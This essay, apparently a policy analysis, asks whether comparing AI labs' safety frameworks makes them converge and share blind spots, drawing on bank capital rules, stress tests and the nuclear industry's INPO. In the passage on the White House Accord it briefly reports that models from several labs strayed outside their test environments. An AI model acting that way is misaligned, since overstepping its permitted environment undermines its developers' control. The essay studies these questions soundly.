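# Does comparing AI labs' safety frameworks make them converge and share blind spots?

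## What is compared, in banking and at AI labs, and by whom

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on how they identify, test for and limit severe risks from those models. The names of these policies vary, but the general term here is safety framework. Regulators, researchers and industry bodies have begun to compare these frameworks and the companies' test results, and some of them give marks. This practice is called peer comparison here, and those who do it are called comparers. Bank supervisors have compared banks in a similar way for decades. Some critics of bank supervision think this pushed banks towards the same ways of measuring risk, so that they misjudged the same dangers and got into trouble together. The question is whether comparing AI labs could have the same effect.

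In an invented example, a research group ranks five labs on how well they test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Lab A comes first because it runs the most tests and documents them best. Newspapers print the ranking, and within a year the other four labs have adopted Lab A's tests. This is an improvement for three of them, which had hardly tested at all before. But Lab A's tests are all written questions, which can't detect that the newest models can coach a beginner through laboratory work from photographs of the bench. Lab E used to run a slow, expensive trial with beginners in a real laboratory, which would have revealed this ability. The trial had earned Lab E few marks, so the lab dropped it to pay for Lab A's tests. Before the ranking, Lab E would have found the danger and could have warned the others. Now all five labs have a shared blind spot, which is a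 danger that several institutions miss for the same reason.

The ranking did not clearly do more harm than good. The net effect depends on how careless the three weak labs were, how useful E's odd trial was, and whether E would have told anyone about it.

### What a safety framework contains

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea of safety frameworks to a 2023 proposal by METR, a research non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models. The first company tried it that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia and four smaller developers. Labs often revise their frameworks, so the details below are as of December 2025.

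A framework starts from a list of risk categories, most commonly biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Fewer frameworks cover mass manipulation, models that copy themselves onto other servers, or models that deceive their developers. Each category is based on a threat model, meaning a plausible route from something the AI can do to a catastrophe.

Capability thresholds describe what a model would have to be able to do before the lab treats the risk as severe. Anthropic set one threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It set a higher one at a model that could substantially speed up the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. OpenAI's "High" level covered models that help novices create known biological or chemical threats. Its "Critical"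 level covered models that let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could carry out the whole job without human help.

To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, the lab runs evaluations, which test what a model can or tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. A clumsy test can make a model look weaker than it is, so several frameworks commit the lab to drawing out the model's full abilities. Most also set times for testing, such as before release.

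Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which a thief could use to run the model. Others limit what users can get out of it. Most frameworks also name conditions under which the lab will hold back a release or stop development until its safeguards are good enough. The last part, governance, covers who inside the company decides, what outsiders get to check, and how the lab changes the policy.

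Safeguards depend on whether a model has reached a threshold, which the lab learns from its evaluations. If the evaluations miss an ability, the lab won't apply the safeguards meant for it, however good they look on paper.

### Who compares the labs

Cataloguing is the mildest form of comparison. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a public index of the frameworks, where METR states that a listing is not an endorsement and that it hopes for "dialogue, comparison, and critique". METR has no power over any lab, beyond causing slight embarrassment by listing companies that made the Seoul promise but had not yet published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. METR also proposed the idea of such frameworks, has drafted examples (which it stresses are illustrations, not recommendations), and offers help to labs that are exploring a policy. A company writing its first framework can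 start from METR's template and a dozen rivals' texts, so the result will very likely resemble them.

Scorers go further, because they decide what counts as good. SaferAI, a French non-profit, marks frameworks against criteria taken from risk management in older dangerous industries, and every lab has fallen well short of full marks. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of independent experts gives companies school grades. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies on 35 indicators, which covered the written frameworks as well as matters such as current harms, research and information sharing. Scorers can affect only a lab's reputation, which may matter to journalists, legislators, investors and the lab's own staff. But a low-scoring lab can also see from its score exactly what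 to change, which it can't see from a catalogue, and the copying in the invented case above began with such scores.

Lawmakers have since turned parts of the voluntary practice into duties. Three regimes matter most.

| Regime | Whom it covers | Main duties | Who enforces it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents. Signatories of the Code also write a safety framework and share it with the regulator | The European Commission's AI Office can demand information, test models and seek restrictions or recalls; fines reach 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Powers date from August 2026 |
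| California's Senate Bill 53 | Largest duties fall on developers with models above 10²⁶ training operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, on lines close to California's | Publish a framework and follow it; report safety incidents within 72 hours | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Due in force in January 2027 |

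The EU Code prescribes more of a lab's methods than California's law does. California's law requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, but lets the developer choose them. Under one of the EU Code's measures that METR excerpts, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, which is harder.

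None of these laws ranks labs, but they make ranking much easier by requiring labs to give comparable documents to the public or to a single regulator. California's law also requires each large developer to explain how it builds "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework, which comes close to requiring labs to look at what other labs do. New York's law creates an office to assess large developers and publish yearly reports. The office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks and insurers.

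Among the groups that make these comparisons, industry bodies have the most inside knowledge. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes papers on good practice, including one on what a safety framework should contain, and its members share information about threats and weaknesses. It can recommend practices to its members but cannot compel members to adopt them.

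A standards body with more reach may follow. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing one before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027.

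In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* still said that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a regulator. The labs' first plan included federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Not every lab favoured a standards body. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against one (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

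The plan is modeled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, but the resemblance is limited. US law requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA. Nobody has yet said what the Standards Authority could do to a lab that ignored it.

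Its planned tasks are clearer. The fullest account is in Chinese. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李, lists support for outside testing before release, rules for reporting safety and security incidents, guidance for labs on carrying out their earlier voluntary promises, and a system for certifying auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself. The US Commerce Department already has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but some in the group doubted that the centre had the resources for the job. Meta and many developers of open models would probably stay outside the first round of assessments. Some in the industry feared that the standards would become a barrier to smaller competitors.

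Certifying auditors may affect convergence more than any written standard. If one body decides who is a competent auditor, auditors will have good reason to learn the methods that body prefers, and they will carry those methods from lab to lab. For now this is speculation about a plan. As far as public reporting shows, the three companies had not announced a launch by early December 2026.

The White House has also begun convening AI companies. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's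 preferred term for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers of control. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave; an internal team that checks those controls; an independent outside auditor or evaluator; and an independent board committee that receives all the reports. Companies are asked to make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, a clause that came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed that models had strayed outside their test environments. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to work out standards and good practice for AI safety.

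All of this is voluntary. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes Trump calling the Accord "almost like a constitution". He also called it morally binding and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, looks after the Accord. The task force formally began work on 15 October, with 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, one of its vice chairs is to build a system for labs to report breaches and similar incidents, but the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

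The Accord contained no dates, but on 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on some. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and will aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

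The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that uses the phrase "minimum internal standards". The phrase could mean one minimum for all six companies, or a separate minimum that each company writes for itself. If each company writes its own, the Accord would do little directly to make the labs alike, although six companies looking for auditors in the same month may well hire some of the same people.

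### What bank supervisors compare

A bank lends mostly other people's money. It owes that money to depositors and other creditors, and must pay it back even if its own loans go bad. The cushion is capital, roughly the shareholders' own stake, which absorbs losses first. Supervisors set a required minimum, following international standards that the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, draws up. In simplified form:

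required capital = 8% × risk weight × size of the loan

A bank needs €8 million of capital for a €100 million loan with a risk weight of 100%. If the risk weight is 50%, it needs €4 million and can use the other €4 million elsewhere. Whoever sets the risk weight therefore has a large effect on how much capital the bank needs.

Under the simpler approach, the rules set the risk weight by type of borrower. Supervisors have also let banks with good enough statistics use internal models, the banks' own estimates of risk, for trading risks since 1996 and for loans since the Basel II agreement of 2004. For a loan, the bank estimates how likely the borrower is to default and, in the advanced version, how much the bank would lose in a default. A formula in the rules turns these estimates into a risk weight. The argument for internal models is that a bank knows its borrowers better than a regulator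 does, but a bank also needs less capital if it estimates its risks low.

That is the main reason supervisors compare. Two banks may hold similar loans but report very different risk weights, and outsiders can't tell whether one bank's customers are safer or its model just rates them as safer. So the Basel Committee and the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, have given many banks the same hypothetical portfolio and asked each to run it through its own model. Because the loans are the same, any difference in the results comes from the models. Supervisors then investigate the outliers, especially those with low estimates, and can order a bank to fix its model or hold more capital.

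Article 78 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, which provides for these exercises, prohibits supervisors from making corrections that push banks towards standard or preferred methods or cause herd behaviour. Herding here means copying others to avoid the disadvantages of standing apart, whatever one's own evidence indicates. Supervisors will give an outlying model the same scrutiny whether the bank has noticed something the others have not or is cutting corners.

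Stress tests are the other big comparison. A stress test estimates a bank's losses and remaining capital in a hypothetical crisis, such as a deep recession with a fall in house prices. In the United States, the Federal Reserve has run large banks' data through its own models. In the EU, banks use their own models under a common scenario and common rules. Both the US and the EU publish each bank's results. A US bank that wants to know how much capital it will need has a motive to learn how the Fed's models work, whether or not it agrees with them.

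Comparisons of AI labs are much looser than those of banks. Banks must give supervisors the numbers they compare, under threat of higher capital requirements. Those who compare AI labs have worked mostly from public documents and whatever test results the labs chose to release, and until the recent laws they could penalize a lab only through bad publicity. They also have no agreed unit of measurement. A supervisor can express a bank's weakness as a shortfall in euros, but nobody can do that for a lab's exposure to biological misuse.

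### Alike in what?

Convergence means that institutions grow more alike over time, but people often use the word without saying in what respect. Labs could converge in at least three respects.

Labs can converge in the wording of their safety frameworks. Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological thresholds are similar, since both depend on whether a model gives real help to people with only basic training. Similar wording is easy to find because the documents are public, but it is the weakest kind of evidence.

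Labs can converge in their methods by using the same kinds of tests, baselines and outside testers. Frameworks with similar wording can still use different methods. OpenAI's threshold measured a model's help against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's measured it against a world without generative AI and concerned additional harm "at severe scale". Two labs could test the same model against these thresholds and reach opposite conclusions in good faith. Conversely, frameworks with little text in common may rely on the same biology questions from the same contractor. A system is a model monoculture when most institutions in it measure risk with the same or very similar models, so one would have to look for it in the labs' methods.

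Labs can also converge in results, so that they pass and fail the same things. If five labs correctly conclude that their models cannot help a novice build a weapon, their agreement is welcome. Agreement is a concern only when the labs are all wrong, and nobody can tell that from the agreement alone.

### From comparison to joint failure

The critics' argument, applied to AI labs, has four links:

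1. Comparison. Someone sets the labs side by side, and the labs care about how they come out.
2. Convergence. They respond by becoming more alike, in methods and not only in wording.
3. Shared error. The methods they now have in common miss some danger that a more varied set of methods would have caught.
4. Joint failure. Because of that error several labs fail in the same period, and the damage is worse than if they had erred separately.

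Any of these can fail to hold. Labs may ignore a ranking, or they may rewrite the document without changing their tests. If they do change their tests, they may copy better ones, as three of the labs did in the invented case, and the remaining errors may then be fewer even if the labs share them. A shared error may not lead to failure, because users may never discover the dangerous ability, or a safeguard unrelated to the evaluation may stop them. Critics fear correlated failure, which means failures that occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Correlated failures are not always worse than independent ones. If one lab's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the chance that at least one lab fails matters more than how many fail together.

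The argument needs all four links to hold, so doubts about them compound. As an illustration rather than an estimate, someone who gave each link a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of all four holding at one in sixteen. Evidence for a single link, such as a pair of frameworks with matching paragraphs, therefore does very little to establish the whole argument.

Labs could also converge and share blind spots without being compared. They hire from the same small pool of researchers, read the same papers and buy tests from the same suppliers, so they would probably grow alike in some respects even if nobody ranked them. In that case, comparison would not have caused their shared blind spots, and ending the rankings would not remove them.

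## The case for comparing labs and setting common standards

Advocates of common standards worry more about the differences between labs than about labs becoming alike. They think outsiders can't tell a careful lab from a careless one, and that other labs may end up matching the careless lab's pace. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) makes this case in detail and proposes a way to put the labs' thresholds on one scale.

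### Why advocates want a common floor

Labs often use private tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so outsiders can't check the decision even though they can read the threshold. A lab that tests very little can release a model early and still claim to keep much the same promises as its competitors, and nobody outside can contradict it.

Differences between labs' triggers put pressure on the stricter labs. Suppose Lab A holds back a new model for three months to build safeguards, while Lab B, with an equally capable model, sets its trigger a little higher, releases at once and wins customers. A's managers can see that B's framework reads much like their own, and some of them will ask why A is still waiting. When one company weakens its triggers, Anterola and colleagues write, "others face pressure to match it rather than maintain stricter safeguards". They call the result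 a race to the bottom. Each lab might prefer that all of them wait, but a lab that waits alone loses customers.

A's caution may also achieve little. If five labs have equally capable models, and someone who wants help with a cyberattack gets it one time in ten at four of them and six times in ten at the fifth, the average is 20%. But attackers can try all five, so the fifth lab largely determines how much help they get. The labs have made similar points. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind wrote that its framework would be effective for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". OpenAI takes account of "marginal risk", meaning the risk that a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. By that measure, one lab's careless release makes the next lab's release look safer.

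Advocates conclude that labs need a common floor, a minimum standard that all must meet and any may exceed. The heads of the leading labs largely agree. By mid-July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each published a plan for regulating the most capable models. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all three wanted outsiders to test models before release and a single body to set standards and certify that labs comply. They disagreed about how much power the government should have, and Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release. All three have a commercial interest in such rules, since a large lab can bear the cost of compliance more easily than a small one.

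On this view, fears of sameness are premature because labs' standards are currently diverging and in places weakening. Anthropic's framework used to list cyberattacks as a risk for which the company had not yet settled on a threshold, but version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. Anthropic also stopped specifying in advance which evaluation results would show that a model had crossed the biological thresholds.

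Such differences can mean that one lab's framework covers a capability and another's does not, as happened with two models from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in two runs out of ten. OpenAI classed the model as "High" risk under its framework, added safeguards and started a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six runs out of ten, but this triggered nothing in Anthropic's framework, which had no cyber threshold.

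The comparison shows a gap in Anthropic's written rules. It doesn't show that Anthropic was careless with the model, since a lab can restrict a model even when no threshold requires it. The comparison is also poor evidence of a race to the bottom. OpenAI applied its cyber threshold two months after Anthropic had dropped its cyber category, whereas a lab in such a race would have weakened its own rules too. Two months may be too short for competitive pressure to have an effect, but the evidence that labs differ is still much stronger than the evidence that one lab's weakness spreads to the others.

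### How a common threshold would work

Anterola and colleagues use "harmonization" to mean a common floor together with a shared way of measuring whether a model has reached it. Any lab could still set stricter thresholds of its own. For misuse, they start from expected harm. For each route that an attacker could take, which they call a pathway, they multiply three numbers:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

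They compare the harm with and without AI for each pathway and add up the differences. Then they multiply the total by a factor for how the lab releases the model. The factor is close to zero if the model never leaves the lab and 1 if any customer can use it online. It is above 1 if the lab publishes the weights, because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

One pathway is ransomware against large companies. The illustrative baseline is 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. A model as capable as Mythos Preview adds 10% more attempts, and 60% of the added attempts succeed. That adds 3,000 successful attacks and $12 billion of harm. The following totals combine ten pathways.

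| How the lab releases the model | Estimated extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Published weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public online access | $67.9 billion |
| Public online access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Inside the lab only | Under $0.01 billion |

They use $1 billion as a reference point. This is the damage figure in California's law, although the law applies it to a single incident and they apply it to a year's total. To reduce damage from $67.9 billion to $1 billion, a lab would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release gives them. Auditors can then ask what share of criminals a lab's identity checks keep out, instead of asking whether it has a "trusted access" programme.

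The estimates are weak, as Anterola and colleagues openly acknowledge. They start from $500 billion a year in harm from cybercrime worldwide, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they chose the release factors themselves. The formula also barely distinguishes more dangerous models from the rest. A model that never completed the simulated network attack would still score about $49.9 billion with public access, because most of the estimated harm comes from phishing, fraud and ordinary malware.

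The cyber trigger they propose uses the simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps, instead of the formula. A model reaches the lowest floor when it can complete the whole attack at least some of the time using no more than 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). They fix the token limit because models succeed more often with more tokens, so a lab could otherwise stay below the floor by allowing fewer in its tests.

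They require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't decide the matter. This doesn't work, because with the type of interval they specify, a single success in ten runs puts the lower end at about 0.25%. Requiring several successes would do what they intend.

No model from before 2026 had completed the attack, but the best ones now can, so the proposal includes higher levels for finding unknown software flaws and breaking into well-defended targets. Labs may set stricter standards than any of these levels require, but if they all rely on the same simulated network, even the strict ones could share a blind spot.

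For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues decline to set a floor. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each. Models already help a lot with planning. But an attacker must also obtain the agent, stabilise it and spread it, which takes materials and hands-on skill. As long as the chance of success at those stages is very low, the overall chance is low too. Nobody can check such estimates against history, because almost no sophisticated attacks have succeeded. There is also no evaluation that covers the whole chain, has been independently validated and still leaves room for stronger models to score higher.

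The closest thing to the missing measurement for biological weapons is a series of trials in which Anthropic tested how much its models helped people write laboratory protocols. Two Claude models raised participants' scores by factors of 1.82 and 1.97, and a later model seemed slightly less helpful. Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise. The proposal rightly doesn't invent a number to fill the gap, but this leaves no common floor for biological weapons, an area where the labs' lower thresholds are already worded fairly similarly.

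The third threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research itself. OpenAI's trigger is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, while Anthropic's is a doubling over a year. If "several months" means three, both amount to the same extra progress. Three months at five times the normal speed yield 15 months' worth of progress, a gain of 12. A year at double speed yields 24 months' worth, which is also a gain of 12. To measure this, the proposal uses a composite score from many public benchmarks and compares a lab's new model with one that it released at least three months earlier:

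rate of progress = (new score − old score) ÷ time between releases

A model crosses the threshold if the yearly gain in score is at least five times the lab's historical rate. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, and 134 days later Mythos Preview scored 161. That is a gain of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the historical rate of 16.4, so Mythos Preview stayed below the threshold.

This threshold is the most usable of the three because anyone with the scores can do the calculation. But a lab that replaced its own threshold with a common floor, built from whatever all the labs already accept, could become laxer. If Anthropic kept up 2.7 times its usual rate for a year, for example, it would exceed the doubling in its own threshold but would never reach the common one.

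Nobody can yet enforce common standards. Anterola and colleagues point out that California's law penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, but no law penalizes it for falling below a shared minimum standard. That gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less in the company's framework.

### Learning from peers what is possible

Comparison can also help a regulator find out what labs could achieve if they tried. Companies usually know this better than their regulators. Economists have studied this problem in industries such as water and electricity, where each company has a local monopoly. If the regulator lets a monopoly charge whatever covers its costs, the company has little reason to cut them. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) proposed tying the price each company receives to the costs of identical companies elsewhere.

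Suppose a water company spends €100 per household and four similar companies spend €90 on average. The regulator lets the first company charge €90. It loses €10 per household until it catches up, and if it cuts its costs to €80 it keeps the €10 difference, because its own savings don't lower its price. Shleifer showed that under this scheme each company cuts its costs by the amount that is best for society. The scheme can cover companies that differ if the regulator can observe the differences and allow for them. He noted that Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, paid hospitals in a very similar way, at rates that depended on the diagnosis.

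A regulator of AI labs would compare their methods and effort instead of their costs. It can't easily know how many weeks of testing a new model needs, or whether a trial with real participants is practical. If one lab runs such a trial, the others will struggle to argue that it's impractical. According to Anterola and colleagues, only Anthropic was running the protocol trials described above, so someone comparing the labs could ask OpenAI and Google why they were not.

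This kind of yardstick only measures companies against each other. If all five water companies have overlooked a cheaper kind of pump, each looks efficient beside the others. Likewise, a ranking of labs won't reveal a blind spot they all share. The water regulator at least gets reliable figures, because costs appear in the accounts every year, whereas the failures that matter most at AI labs are too rare to count.

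The method also depends on companies making their own choices. In the invented example of the five labs, Lab E's slow trial with beginners could have taught a regulator something because the other labs weren't doing it. Once all labs run the same required tests, a comparison still shows who runs them badly, but it shows much less about what other approaches are possible. So the advocates' goal of common measurement partly conflicts with their goal of learning from the best lab.

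### The record in nuclear power

The best evidence that peer comparison can improve safety comes from American nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect and rate their plants, and by the end of 1980 every utility operating or building a nuclear plant had joined.

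*Hostages of Each Other*, by Rees, describes how this changed the industry. The title refers to the utilities' main motive, the fear that an accident at any plant could ruin them all. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, gave the same explanation in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. The utilities also hoped to avoid stricter regulation, according to *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), a paper Stoneturn Consultants wrote for a federal commission. The paper relies heavily on Rees's research, which included well over 100 interviews.

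AI labs are in a similar position, since a disaster at one would probably bring new restrictions on all of them. But AI labs compete for the same customers, whereas most of the utilities were local monopolies and lost nothing by helping each other.

An INPO team of about 20 people, many on loan from other utilities, spent two weeks at a plant, and INPO then graded it from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president told the utilities' chief executives all the grades at a private meeting, and those with bad grades had to explain themselves to the rest. Stoneturn Consultants describe this as "management by embarrassment". Wallace (2011) noted in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that the grades also affected what a plant paid for insurance. The NRC ordered a shutdown of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where inspectors had reported employees asleep on the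 job, and INPO's harsh criticism then contributed to several top executives losing their jobs.

INPO kept the grades secret from the public so that plant staff would speak freely to its inspectors, and it fought the campaigner Ralph Nader in court for nine years to keep them secret. Groups that grade AI labs publish their grades but have no inspectors inside the labs.

*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) used unplanned outages to assess whether the plants became safer. Most of these outages begin with an emergency shutdown of the reactor, which usually follows a malfunction and puts heavy strain on the equipment. The data covered 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants between 1976 and 1991, and the analysis controlled for factors such as the time since a plant had last refuelled. Compared with 1976–79, the average risk of an unplanned outage was 20% lower in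 1980–85 and 49% lower in 1986–91.

Most of the fall came at plants that started with high risks, and no plant got significantly worse. The plants' results converged because the weak ones caught up, which is what advocates of comparison hope for. Wallace, a former nuclear executive, reported even larger improvements over a longer period. By his figures, a typical plant went from seven automatic shutdowns a year in the 1980s to none by 2011, and radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

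It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. David and colleagues say the NRC led the safety effort by requiring better control rooms and more training, inspecting plants more closely and keeping several of them shut for years. The number of full-scale control-room simulators rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988. All the utilities joined INPO so quickly that there was no group of plants overseen only by the NRC to compare against, so the figures don't show how much each organization contributed.

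Other changes may also explain the improvement. Many managers who came in after the accident had learned their habits in the Navy's nuclear programme. In 1988 the NRC began to require plants to estimate systematically what could go wrong and how likely it was, and researchers quoted in UCLA Anderson Review credit these assessments with some of the improvement. Hausman (2014), in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, found that safety may have improved after the late 1990s at plants that had to sell their power in competitive markets, where managers have an interest in avoiding safety incidents. Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected several problems in this line of research and found a much smaller effect.

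INPO probably did help, given how closely it inspected plants and how much a bad grade could hurt an executive. But its example supports comparison by expert inspectors, backed by a regulator that can close a plant, much more strongly than it supports ranking labs on the documents they publish.

INPO's rankings of American plants also could not show how those plants compared with foreign ones. When INPO made that comparison in the mid-1980s, it found that American plants lagged behind those in Germany, France, Japan and Switzerland.

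In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, called this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. INPO had by then been evaluating plants for about two decades, and one of its main jobs was to share the lessons of each plant's problems with the others. Yet an NRC task force concluded that the owner, the industry and the NRC itself had all failed to review adequately what had happened at other plants. The corrosion surprised both the regulator and the industry, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the lessons learned, although two such cases had occurred in 1987.

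## The case that comparison leads labs to fail together

Since at least 2000, some economists and bank supervisors have argued that measuring risk in the same way across banks can make the financial system more fragile, even if it makes each bank look safer. They were writing about banks, so applying their arguments to AI labs is an inference. They also disagree about how much to change. Some would stop supervisors from modelling risk at all, while two of the best-known warnings came from Federal Reserve officials who strongly supported stress tests.

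### Shared risk limits

Avinash Persaud, a banker at State Street, made the argument in *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge* (2000) and developed it in *Liquidity Black Holes* (2002). Many banks rely on value at risk, an estimate of the loss a bank should exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in a hundred. The estimate rises when prices swing more widely or when the bank's assets start to rise and fall together. Banks usually set a limit for it, and a bank that reaches its limit sells some of its riskiest assets.

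Selling works as long as somebody else wants to buy. Persaud imagines a market with two traders, where one always wants bonds when the other wants cash, so they can trade without moving the price. In a market with 10,000 traders who all want to sell at once, the price has to fall a long way before anyone will buy. Banks with the same kind of limit are like the 10,000 traders. When prices fall, several of them reach their limits and sell, which makes prices fall further and swing more and takes other banks to their limits too. Some banks then sell unrelated assets, so the trouble spreads to banks that never held the first asset.

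Persaud thinks the models also help start the herding. They rate a market as safe when it has been calm, so banks crowd into it until it is no longer safe. He concludes, "Where herding is prevalent, high standards are good; common standards are bad." Banks may herd without copying each other. CFA Institute (2013) summarises research on German shares in which much of the herding by large investors appeared unintentional. The researchers thought that common risk models, which regulators often encourage or impose, could explain it.

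Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001), in *An Academic Response to Basel II*, explain why banks' models fail to predict such crashes. The models treat market risk as if, like the weather, it were unaffected by forecasts, but banks move prices when they act on their forecasts. In calm times banks' differing decisions roughly cancel out, but in a crisis banks with similar models all sell. Daníelsson and colleagues cite simulations in which value-at-risk rules made price falls deeper and longer, because the rules also restrained bolder investors who would otherwise have bought. They object to this way of measuring risk, not to regulation itself.

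They also pointed out that value at risk doesn't measure the most a bank could lose. If a bank's value at risk is $1 million, its maximum loss might be $1.1 million or $100 million, so every bank that relies on the figure has the same blind spot.

The chain of forced sales has no obvious counterpart among AI labs. One bank's sales reduce the value of what other banks hold, but a lab that misses a dangerous ability in its own model doesn't make other labs' models more dangerous. The banks' blind spot applies more readily to AI labs, because a test that only shows whether a model has crossed a threshold can't show how far beyond it the model might go.

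Persaud's point about crowding into whatever looks safe may also apply to AI safeguards. If every lab adopted the safeguard that scored best in a ranking, attackers would gain more by getting around it, because one method would work on every lab's models. Successful attacks should therefore spread more easily between labs as their safeguards become more alike. The best counterargument comes from cryptography, where experts deliberately concentrate on a few public algorithms so that many people look for flaws in them. For AI safeguards, that would work only if experts usually found flaws before attackers did and labs could repair them quickly.

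### Safer banks in a riskier system

In 2011 Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the ecologist Robert May compared banking systems to food webs in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*. Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?* quotes their claim that when all banks do the same thing, they can minimise each bank's risk while maximising the chance that the whole system collapses.

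A bank can become safer while the banking system becomes riskier, as in this invented example. Two banks can invest in two kinds of loan, whose losses are independent. In any year, each kind has a 10% chance of losing 40% of its value and a 1% chance of losing everything. A bank fails if it loses more than 30% of its money. A bank that holds only one kind therefore fails whenever that kind loses value, but a bank that holds half of each can survive a 40% loss on one of them.

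| | A given bank fails | Both banks fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds a different kind of loan | 11% | 1.2% | 20.8% |
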